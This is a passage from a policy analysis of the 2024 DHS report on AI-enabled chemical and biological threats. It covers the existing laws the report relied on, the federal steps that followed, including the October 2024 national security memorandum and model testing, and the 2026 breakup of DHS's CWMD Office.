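Renewal of the chemical plant security programme was still blocked in the Senate in mid-2024, when Callahan gave her interviews, according to Florida Politics (2024). CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that Congress had not restored the programme three years after it lapsed. CISA still offers voluntary assessments, but it lost staff in fiscal year 2025, and GAO has since examined how the cuts affected CISA's services to the industry.

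### What existing law could reach

DHS proposed using existing laws. It pointed to export controls, intellectual property and foreign investment review, according to FedScoop, and Callahan added technology transfer, privacy, cybersecurity and criminal law. These laws cover very different subjects, and she did not explain in detail how any of them would apply.

Of the existing laws, export controls go furthest. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that the Commerce Department controls proprietary information about producing dangerous pathogens and toxins, while the State Department applies stricter rules to biological agents adapted for military use. Telling a foreign citizen such information counts as an export even if both people are in the same American office. A company could therefore be liable if its public model gave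 controlled information to foreign users, so it has reason to test the model carefully.

Neither department controls information that is already public. Much of a chatbot's information about biology comes from published work, although Bloomfield and colleagues think a model could combine public facts into something new that export rules do cover. The rules also do not apply when an American company's model gives a dangerous answer to an American in the United States, because nothing has been exported.

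Export controls can also obstruct the testing that DHS wanted. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign citizens, and a company may need a licence before it shows them what its model produced. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. The Commerce Department requires no licence for much of this information if the expert comes from one of 43 mostly allied countries, but the State Department has no comparable exemption for biological agents. In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", including export controls. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a narrow exemption for genuine safety tests. The conflict illustrates what DHS meant by hurdles between agencies, since one part of government could delay work that another was asking for.

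The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It could object if a company tied to a hostile government tried to buy the maker of a biological design tool. It has no authority over a foreign customer who subscribes to the tool or downloads one that its developers have published.

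Intellectual property law is a weaker tool. Callahan gave FedScoop the example of someone using copyrighted material to create a threat, but copyright law will not deter an attacker who is willing to use a chemical weapon. A publisher could sue a developer that copied its journals without permission, which might keep some specialist material out of training data. But copyright protects the way an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself, and the publisher may prefer to sell the developer a licence.

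Callahan did not say which technology transfer rules she meant. The term usually refers to passing research from universities and government laboratories to companies, and a federal agency can attach conditions to research it funds or owns. Those conditions would not apply to a private developer working with its own money.

Biden's 2023 order gave the government a more direct power over developers. Using the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry for national defence, he told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain. The government could then learn that a model was dangerous, but this part of the order did not let it stop the release.

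Callahan told the Washington AI Network that scattered authority was "a strength and a weakness". The government had no unified front, but it could approach a problem from several directions. This works where at least one of the laws covers what a company is doing, but none of the laws she listed clearly allowed an agency to stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model to American customers.

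### Why DHS did not ask for new powers

Callahan told Nover that DHS was not seeking "any new authorities or regulations in the first instance". She attributed the reasoning to Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who thought regulation reacts to events and cannot keep up with the technology. She told FedScoop that regulation addresses "probably yesterday's problem". Under her plan, the government would first write standards with the developers, then enforce existing laws where it could, and go to Congress only after it had found gaps.

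The report is a cautious answer to Biden's request for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" AI models. The word "or" gave DHS some room, and its proposals for standard tests and reporting are a form of oversight. But Biden had also asked DHS to cover requirements, and it mostly proposed voluntary measures. Callahan said that Biden shared Mayorkas's doubts about regulation, but in the same order Biden had told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory.

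Mayorkas's argument is strongest against rules that name particular hazards, because a list of dangerous sequences is out of date as soon as somebody designs a new one. It is much weaker against rules that set a goal. CFATS had 18 performance standards, such as controlling access and reporting incidents, and let each site decide how to meet them. Sites entered and left the programme as their stocks changed. A law requiring developers to test for biological risk before release could work the same way, with officials updating the questions as models improved.

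DHS had argued for binding rules in chemistry. Murray wrote that the voluntary scheme was "in no way a replacement" for CFATS, and that steady regulation helped companies budget for security years ahead. She was defending her own programme, but the companies it regulated also wanted to keep it. HS Today's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* quotes the head of the chemical distributors' trade association, who had lobbied for renewal and listed "emerging artificial intelligence risks" among the threats his members would now face alone.

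A student who had read about the DHS report reached the opposite conclusion from Callahan in an opinion article for the Michigan Review, a student newspaper. The article argued that the United States had to adopt "European-style regulations", together with open collaboration, to reduce CBRN threats. Callahan's story about online advertising arguably supports the student's view more than her own.

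The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has since recommended mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders above a minimum length, including orders from private companies. An open letter republished by HEAL Security has also backed a mandate, noting that many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily. A mandate would therefore cost those suppliers little and mainly affect competitors that do not screen.

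The best defence of DHS's position is that a new AI law could have taken years to pass, while companies were willing to cooperate immediately. Congress had just let an existing programme lapse because one senator objected, despite near-unanimous support in the House, and had almost let the CWMD Office lapse too. There was also no agreed test or cut-off that a law could use.

That justifies starting with voluntary standards for AI models. It does not explain waiting to change the older rules, since Callahan wanted DHS to identify gaps before going to Congress, and DHS had already described some gaps as "known". Callahan also accepted that the safe harbor for people who report hazards might need regulation.

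### Changes inside the government

DHS addressed many of its recommendations to federal agencies, which the President could direct without Congress. According to FedScoop, DHS wanted to add AI to the plan for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy and to three of Biden's national security memorandums. Memorandum 15 covers biological threats and pandemics, 16 covers the security of food and agriculture, and 19 covers terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction and the security of nuclear and radioactive material.

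Adding AI to existing plans is useful because the plans already assign responsibilities to each agency. Memorandum 19 may have been the most useful of the three. It covers the nuclear and radiological threats that DHS had mostly left to the Energy Department, and would have given several agencies a reason to consider how AI affects those threats. But a memorandum binds only agencies, not companies, and a later president can replace it.

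DHS also wanted "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and CBRN. Without it, if a chatbot combined public facts into a dangerous explanation, one agency might treat the result as classified and another might not. Staff at the first agency could not then discuss it with a developer who has no clearance, even though the developer's own model wrote it. Common rules would also have helped with Callahan's plan to turn classified expertise into unclassified guidance for AI companies.

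MeriTalk reports that DHS wanted agencies to include AI-related CBRN threats in the intelligence they regularly share with each other and with state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Callahan expected local police to be the first to come across a threat because they deal with the public every day. To act on a warning, officers would need to know what to look for, perhaps suspicious purchases, and not just that AI may lower barriers to weapons.

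DHS suggested using its own Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to share information with industry. Biden had ordered the department to set up the board, a group of outside experts and officials who could only advise, to address AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. That infrastructure includes the chemical industry, so the board was a reasonable place to discuss chemical risks. DHS also wanted one federal body to teach policymakers, scientists and the public what AI could do and what risks it carried.

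A department spokesperson told Nextgov that the CWMD Office would work through existing coordination groups and consider AI when assessing threats and buying equipment for its partners (*DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024).

### Using AI to detect and trace weapons

Biden had also asked how AI could help counter CBRN threats, which was closer to the office's usual work. The office already used AI for detection, and Callahan told Nover that it was also trying to search published material with AI for signs of a biological threat in the country. According to Axios, DHS also saw uses in disease surveillance and diagnosis, and thought pattern-recognition software might detect preparations for an attack.

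Detection is hard mainly because real threats are so rare. Suppose that a scanner checks a million cargo containers, one of which holds a weapon. The scanner catches 99% of weapons and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless containers:

0.001 × 999,999 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Officers would have to search about a thousand containers to find one weapon. If AI cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, they would have to search about a hundred. These invented numbers illustrate why better algorithms can be valuable even when they catch no more weapons than the old ones. Fewer false alarms also make tired staff less likely to ignore a real alarm.

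DHS called for AI tools that could help trace a chemical or biological attack to its source. Investigators can compare the impurities in a chemical, or the genetic sequence of a pathogen, with samples of known origin. AI could make the comparison faster and more sensitive, but it cannot make up for missing samples. A confident but wrong answer could be dangerous if it led one government to blame another, so investigators would need to know how the tool reached its conclusion.

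The department also wanted AI to help monitor compliance with international weapons agreements. The treaty banning chemical weapons has an inspectorate that could use such tools on the declarations and samples it already collects. AI could also search trade records or scientific papers for signs of biological weapons work, but the treaty banning those weapons has no inspectors, and no international body has the authority to visit laboratories routinely to check the findings.

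## What was acted on before and after the order was revoked

When DHS released the full report in June 2024, it made only one firm promise, that the CWMD Office would build AI into its own risk assessments, planning and buying. A spokesperson said in a statement that Defense One published that the office would "explore how to operationalize" DHS's recommendations to developers, laboratories and the rest of the government.

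On 1 July, Callahan told the Washington AI Network podcast that her office was working on an implementation plan, though it was "still early days". She said guidance would probably reach developers mainly through the AI Safety Institute, which had just hired people to work on chemical and biological threats.

In late September, Callahan spoke at Georgia Tech about her office's research into AI that could help analysts judge biological hazards faster. Georgia Tech's article on the visit discusses the report but doesn't mention the plan. A university news story is an unlikely place to announce a plan, so it is unclear whether the office ever finished it.

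Many of the federal steps that match a recommendation come from a national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Others come from testing and detection work in 2026. The available accounts of these steps do not credit the DHS report, so the last column shows only how closely each step matches a recommendation.

| DHS recommendation | Matching federal step | Date | Link to the report |
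|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions and danger thresholds | Biden told the AI Safety Institute to write guidance on measuring chemical and biological risk; its successor helped to produce the DualChem benchmark | October 2024; October 2026 | Same direction, but no threshold |
| Outside testing of models | The institute signed agreements with developers, and its successor extended them to five companies | August 2024; May 2026 | Same direction, with the government as tester |
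| Safe harbor for people who report hazards | Not established | | |
| Protection of sensitive data; staged release of models | Biden asked for voluntary standards on publishing data and models | October 2024 | Closest link: Biden tied this task to section 4.4 of the 2023 order |
| Security for model weights | Not established | | |
| Identity checks for high-risk databases and tools | Not established | | |
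| Oversight of cloud labs | Biden told agencies to support tools for screening cloud lab orders | October 2024 | Same direction |
| A responsible official in each biological laboratory | Not established | | |
| CBRN training for evaluators | Not established | | |
| Common classification rules | Biden told some agencies to consider AI when they updated their secrecy policies | October 2024 | Same direction, but much narrower |
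| AI in the biodefense plan and three older memorandums | Not established | | |
| Information sharing between agencies | Biden told agencies to send model test results to the institute within 30 days | October 2024 | Same direction, but narrower |
| AI for detecting and tracing weapons | DHS asked companies for ideas and opened a prize competition | May and September 2026 | Same direction |

"Not established" leaves open whether an agency acted. Some of this work would be internal or classified.

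### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden addressed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the secretaries of homeland security, commerce, energy and defence, among others. He issued it to meet a requirement in section 4.8 of his 2023 order, according to *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington. He would therefore have needed to issue a memorandum even if DHS had never written its report.

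Biden gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier (most advanced) models before their release (White House, 2024). The institute had to assess whether a model could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks or behave maliciously on its own. It would then give its findings to the developer, other agencies and the President's national security adviser. The instruction was "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer could refuse.

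The institute had already signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, so it could start testing without waiting for the deadline.

DHS had recommended that the government not red-team private models. Six months after receiving that advice, Biden told a government body to test them. He also told the institute to write guidance for developers, as Callahan had wanted. The guidance had to cover how to measure whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, how to prevent misuse and how to check that safeguards work. It did not have to cover the point at which a model becomes unacceptably dangerous, so still no one was responsible for the cut-offs DHS had proposed.

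The memorandum gives deadlines as numbers of days. Counted from 24 October 2024, those for chemical and biological risk fell on these dates:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue tests of at least two models before release | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Issue guidance to developers | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Seek to bring together universities and publishers to write voluntary standards | National Science Foundation | 22 April 2025 |
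| Write a roadmap for classified tests | Energy, DHS and the institute | 22 May 2025 |
| Support AI and computing work to improve biosecurity | Several agencies, including DHS | 21 June 2025 |
| Set up a pilot project for classified tests | Energy | 21 July 2025 |
| Write guidance on research done by computer | White House offices | 17 April 2026 |

Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) also gave April as the deadline for the two model tests. Outside experts told Roll Call that the deadlines were short because the technology was developing quickly.

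Nuclear and radiological testing was further ahead. The Energy Department had to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test models quickly using classified threat information and nuclear secrets. It had to build automated tests, let people red-team models by hand, and set up the technical and legal means to move a company's model into a secure facility. It was supposed to evaluate a frontier model by April 2025, both as released and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make it more dangerous. The testing would have covered radiological weapons, which DHS had largely left out.

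For classified chemical and biological tests, Biden asked only for a roadmap and then a pilot project. This reversed the order of urgency Callahan had described, in which AI was further along in chemistry and biology than in nuclear weapons. The most likely explanation is that the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience handling nuclear secrets, while several agencies share responsibility for chemical and biological threats.

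Biden said the roadmap had to consider safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". Someone testing a model's advice about a biological weapon has to judge whether the advice is any good, and may want to try parts of it. A foreign government that heard about such work in a secret American laboratory might suspect a weapons programme.

DHS had a continuing duty to support these classified tests by supplying expertise and information about threats, judging whether proposed tests were feasible, helping to interpret the results and advising on how to reduce the risk. The CWMD Office was the obvious part of the department to do this, but Biden did not name it in that instruction or set a deadline. Without a deadline, such a duty is easy to neglect when priorities change.

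Biden told agencies to support the development of tools for cloud labs that could screen "complete orders or data streams". Screening a whole order is better than checking each item separately, because an attacker could split a dangerous job into pieces that look harmless alone. But the instruction did not require any laboratory to use the tools, and the agencies had to act only "as appropriate".

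Biden came closest to the DHS report in his instruction to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research. He told it to try to convene universities and scientific publishers to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data that someone could misuse. He described this work as furthering the activities in section 4.4 of the 2023 order, the section that had required the DHS report. But section 4.4 also covered the National Academies study and DNA screening, so he may not have had the DHS recommendations in mind.

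The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) states that the foundation must "convene" these groups, but Biden wrote that it should "seek to convene" them. The summary also omits the chemical half of the tasks because the centre was writing about biosecurity. A reader who relied on it would think the memorandum differs more from the DHS report than it does.

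Like the report, the memorandum treats chemical and biological threats together and leaves nuclear and radiological ones to the Energy Department, but the departments had already divided the work that way while DHS was writing the report. Other agencies had seen the DHS findings before the report was finished, so the findings probably had some influence on the memorandum, though its chemical and biological tasks do not mention the report.

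### What ended with the order

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Callahan resigned the same day. The memorandum was 88 days old, and its earliest deadlines for chemical and biological work were still 92 days away. Agencies could have started that work, but they had not yet been required to finish any of it.

The revocation had little legal effect on the DHS report. Nine months earlier, DHS had delivered the evaluation and report that Biden asked for in section 4.4. He had not used that section to order anyone to carry out the recommendations, so there was no such instruction to cancel.

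The order's continuing instructions lost their force when it was revoked. For CBRN risk, the most important was the reporting requirement for developers of the largest models. Without it, the government had to rely on what developers chose to share. Biden had based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, which is still law, so a president could reinstate it.

Much of the rest did not depend on the order. The companies had made their commitments voluntarily, and their agreements with the AI Safety Institute continued after the Commerce Department renamed it. The National Academies also finished the study that Biden had requested.

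It was less clear whether the memorandum still applied. Biden had issued it as a separate directive, so revoking the order did not automatically cancel it. But he had written it to fulfil the order, and several of its tasks built on work that the order had started. A national security memorandum also binds only agencies, and a president can set one aside without announcing it. Officials who missed the April deadline would probably have faced few consequences, since the White House had just rejected the policy behind it.

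The revocation is limited evidence that DHS should have asked for a new law. A law requiring developers to test their models would have survived, while DHS's plan relied on voluntary cooperation and presidential instructions and lost its backing when the order was revoked. But the chemical security rules and the CWMD Office were both established by law, and neither survived.

### The CWMD Office under Trump

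The office's troubles resumed within a month. On 19 February 2025, Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), placed a staff member at DHS. He began targeting the CWMD Office's programme for detecting biological agents, according to *Agency Breakdown Department of Homeland Security DHS* (2026), a chronology by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the administration. On 14 February, DOGE had fired an estimated 130 people at CISA, the DHS agency that Biden had told to apply the AI Safety Institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

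Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reported that DOGE was about to close the office, which then had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. The article called the office a target of opportunity because Congress had never properly settled its future after the 2023 deadline.

Callahan, by then out of government, defended her old office in an article for The Hill, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She opened with a scenario in which a swarm of drones sprays a chemical over a packed stadium, and noted that the technology already exists. The example was well chosen for a general audience, because a drone attack is easier to picture than a chatbot giving laboratory advice and the office worked every week to detect chemicals at large events.

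The office remained open through 2025. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports 1,020 operations, engagements, training sessions and exercises that year in 48 states and territories. The office's mobile teams, which lend detection equipment and staff to local police, carried out 132 operations. Callahan said in July 2024 that the teams went out about 200 times a year. The lower 2025 figure suggests a decline, unless DHS counted the deployments differently.

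DHS's figures need some caution, because the department credits BioWatch, its network of air samplers, with supporting more than 1,300 events, training sessions and exercises, more than the total for the whole office. That total presumably leaves out events that the office supported but did not run.

The 2025 tally includes no work on AI models, which is weak evidence that the office had dropped the subject. The tally counts operations and training sessions, so it would not include a few specialists advising the AI Safety Institute. Nor would it show whether the office had added AI to its risk assessments, which was the firm promise of June 2024.

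Congress broke up the office in the DHS spending act for 2026, which became law on 30 April. The Trump administration had proposed abolishing it in two successive budget requests. The second would have moved the office's work on strategy, risk and threat analysis into a new unit at CISA. Congress spread the functions more widely, as the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) shows.

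More than half of the roughly $370 million went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which took over training, support for biological detection and a programme that equips big cities to find radioactive material. Customs and Border Protection received the large radiation scanners. The department's Science and Technology Directorate took over the research, and the Secretary's office took over CBRN risk assessment and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, with $57 million between them.

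The breakup also divided responsibility for the June 2024 promise. The Secretary's office is now responsible for adding AI to risk assessments, while several agencies plan for and buy their own detectors. Each could take AI into account, but none of them wrote the report, and the official who championed it left 15 months before the breakup.

A civil service coordinator now oversees the work in place of an assistant secretary. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog by a chemical security specialist, expected this to reduce the subject's influence in the department considerably. The blog approved of some of the transfers, such as giving the scanners to the border officers who use them and the training to FEMA, which already ran much of the department's training. In May 2026 it noted that Congress had not rewritten the law that established the office, which still provides for an assistant secretary,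 and said Congress should now set out what the coordinated effort had to achieve.

This is a reasonable middle position. Agencies may well buy equipment more efficiently themselves than through a small central office, and the detection work continues. But a central office is best at work like the AI report, which required one group to talk to developers, scientists and several departments about a threat that none of them was responsible for.

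Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, was much more critical in a July 2026 report. He found that the administration had removed more than 1,300 people from the parts of DHS that prevent, counter and respond to terrorism, and had weakened or dismantled programmes that prepare for weapons of mass destruction. The committee's press release, *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure*, summarises the findings.

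Peters is an opponent of the administration, and his figure covers far more than the CWMD Office, which never had 1,300 employees. The press release does not mention AI. His findings are relevant to the DHS recommendations mainly because many of those recommendations relied on existing staff. Sharing intelligence with local police, for example, takes analysts to write the warnings and people to explain them.

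In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would dissolve the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and move its functions to other offices. The centre had looked for gaps in what the intelligence agencies knew about weapons of mass destruction. DHS had wanted agencies to include AI in the intelligence they already shared on CBRN threats, but by the middle of 2026 two of the bodies best placed to do that no longer existed.

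### Testing and detection in 2026

Testing of AI models, by contrast, continued. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name and extended its testing to more companies, which is close to the arrangement in Biden's memorandum. Trump's officials may have been following the memorandum, or they may have arrived at a similar arrangement independently, since any government that wants to know what these models can do has to ask the developers for access.

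In the memorandum, Biden told the institute to report its findings to the President, other agencies and developers, but did not require it to tell the public. He had allowed the centre to publish its assessments, but the administration stopped this in June 2026.

DHS itself was most active on detection, the part of the report closest to its usual work. In May 2026 it asked companies how AI could improve biosurveillance, which at DHS covers detecting biological, chemical and agricultural threats. In September its Science and Technology Directorate opened a prize competition for AI methods that help identify biological threats. Biosurveillance had become one of the directorate's top three priorities, according to *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026, FedScoop).

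Julie Brewer, the directorate's deputy under secretary, promised "large investments" and new staff to lead the work but did not give a budget. The administration had asked for slightly less money for the directorate for 2027 than the year before, though it wrote that request before Congress moved the CWMD Office's research there. The department has long tested detectors in the New York subway, where Brewer said a typical box holds about 16 technologies. It may add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle.

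Samuel Howerton, the directorate's chief scientist, said he regularly thinks about biological agents escaping because of people with "nefarious intent" or scientists' own foolishness. DHS had warned about both deliberate and accidental harm in 2024. But Wilkinson's article does not mention the 2024 report, and the department had worked on biosurveillance since its early days, so officials could have made these plans without the report.

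The breakup of the CWMD Office makes the plans harder to carry out because three parts of DHS would now have to work on them together. Brewer wanted to combine the data the government already has, but the centre that does this now belongs to the Secretary's office, while FEMA runs the biological support programme and her directorate does the research. David Alexander, her senior science adviser, said that solving the problem would take a blend of sensors, data analysis and the systems that connect them.

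DHS had also recommended using AI to trace attacks to their source, but tracing has received much less money than detection. In the 2026 act, Congress gave the directorate $21 million to develop detectors and $2 million for technical forensics, which includes tracing materials to their origin. Neither figure shows how much of the work involves AI.
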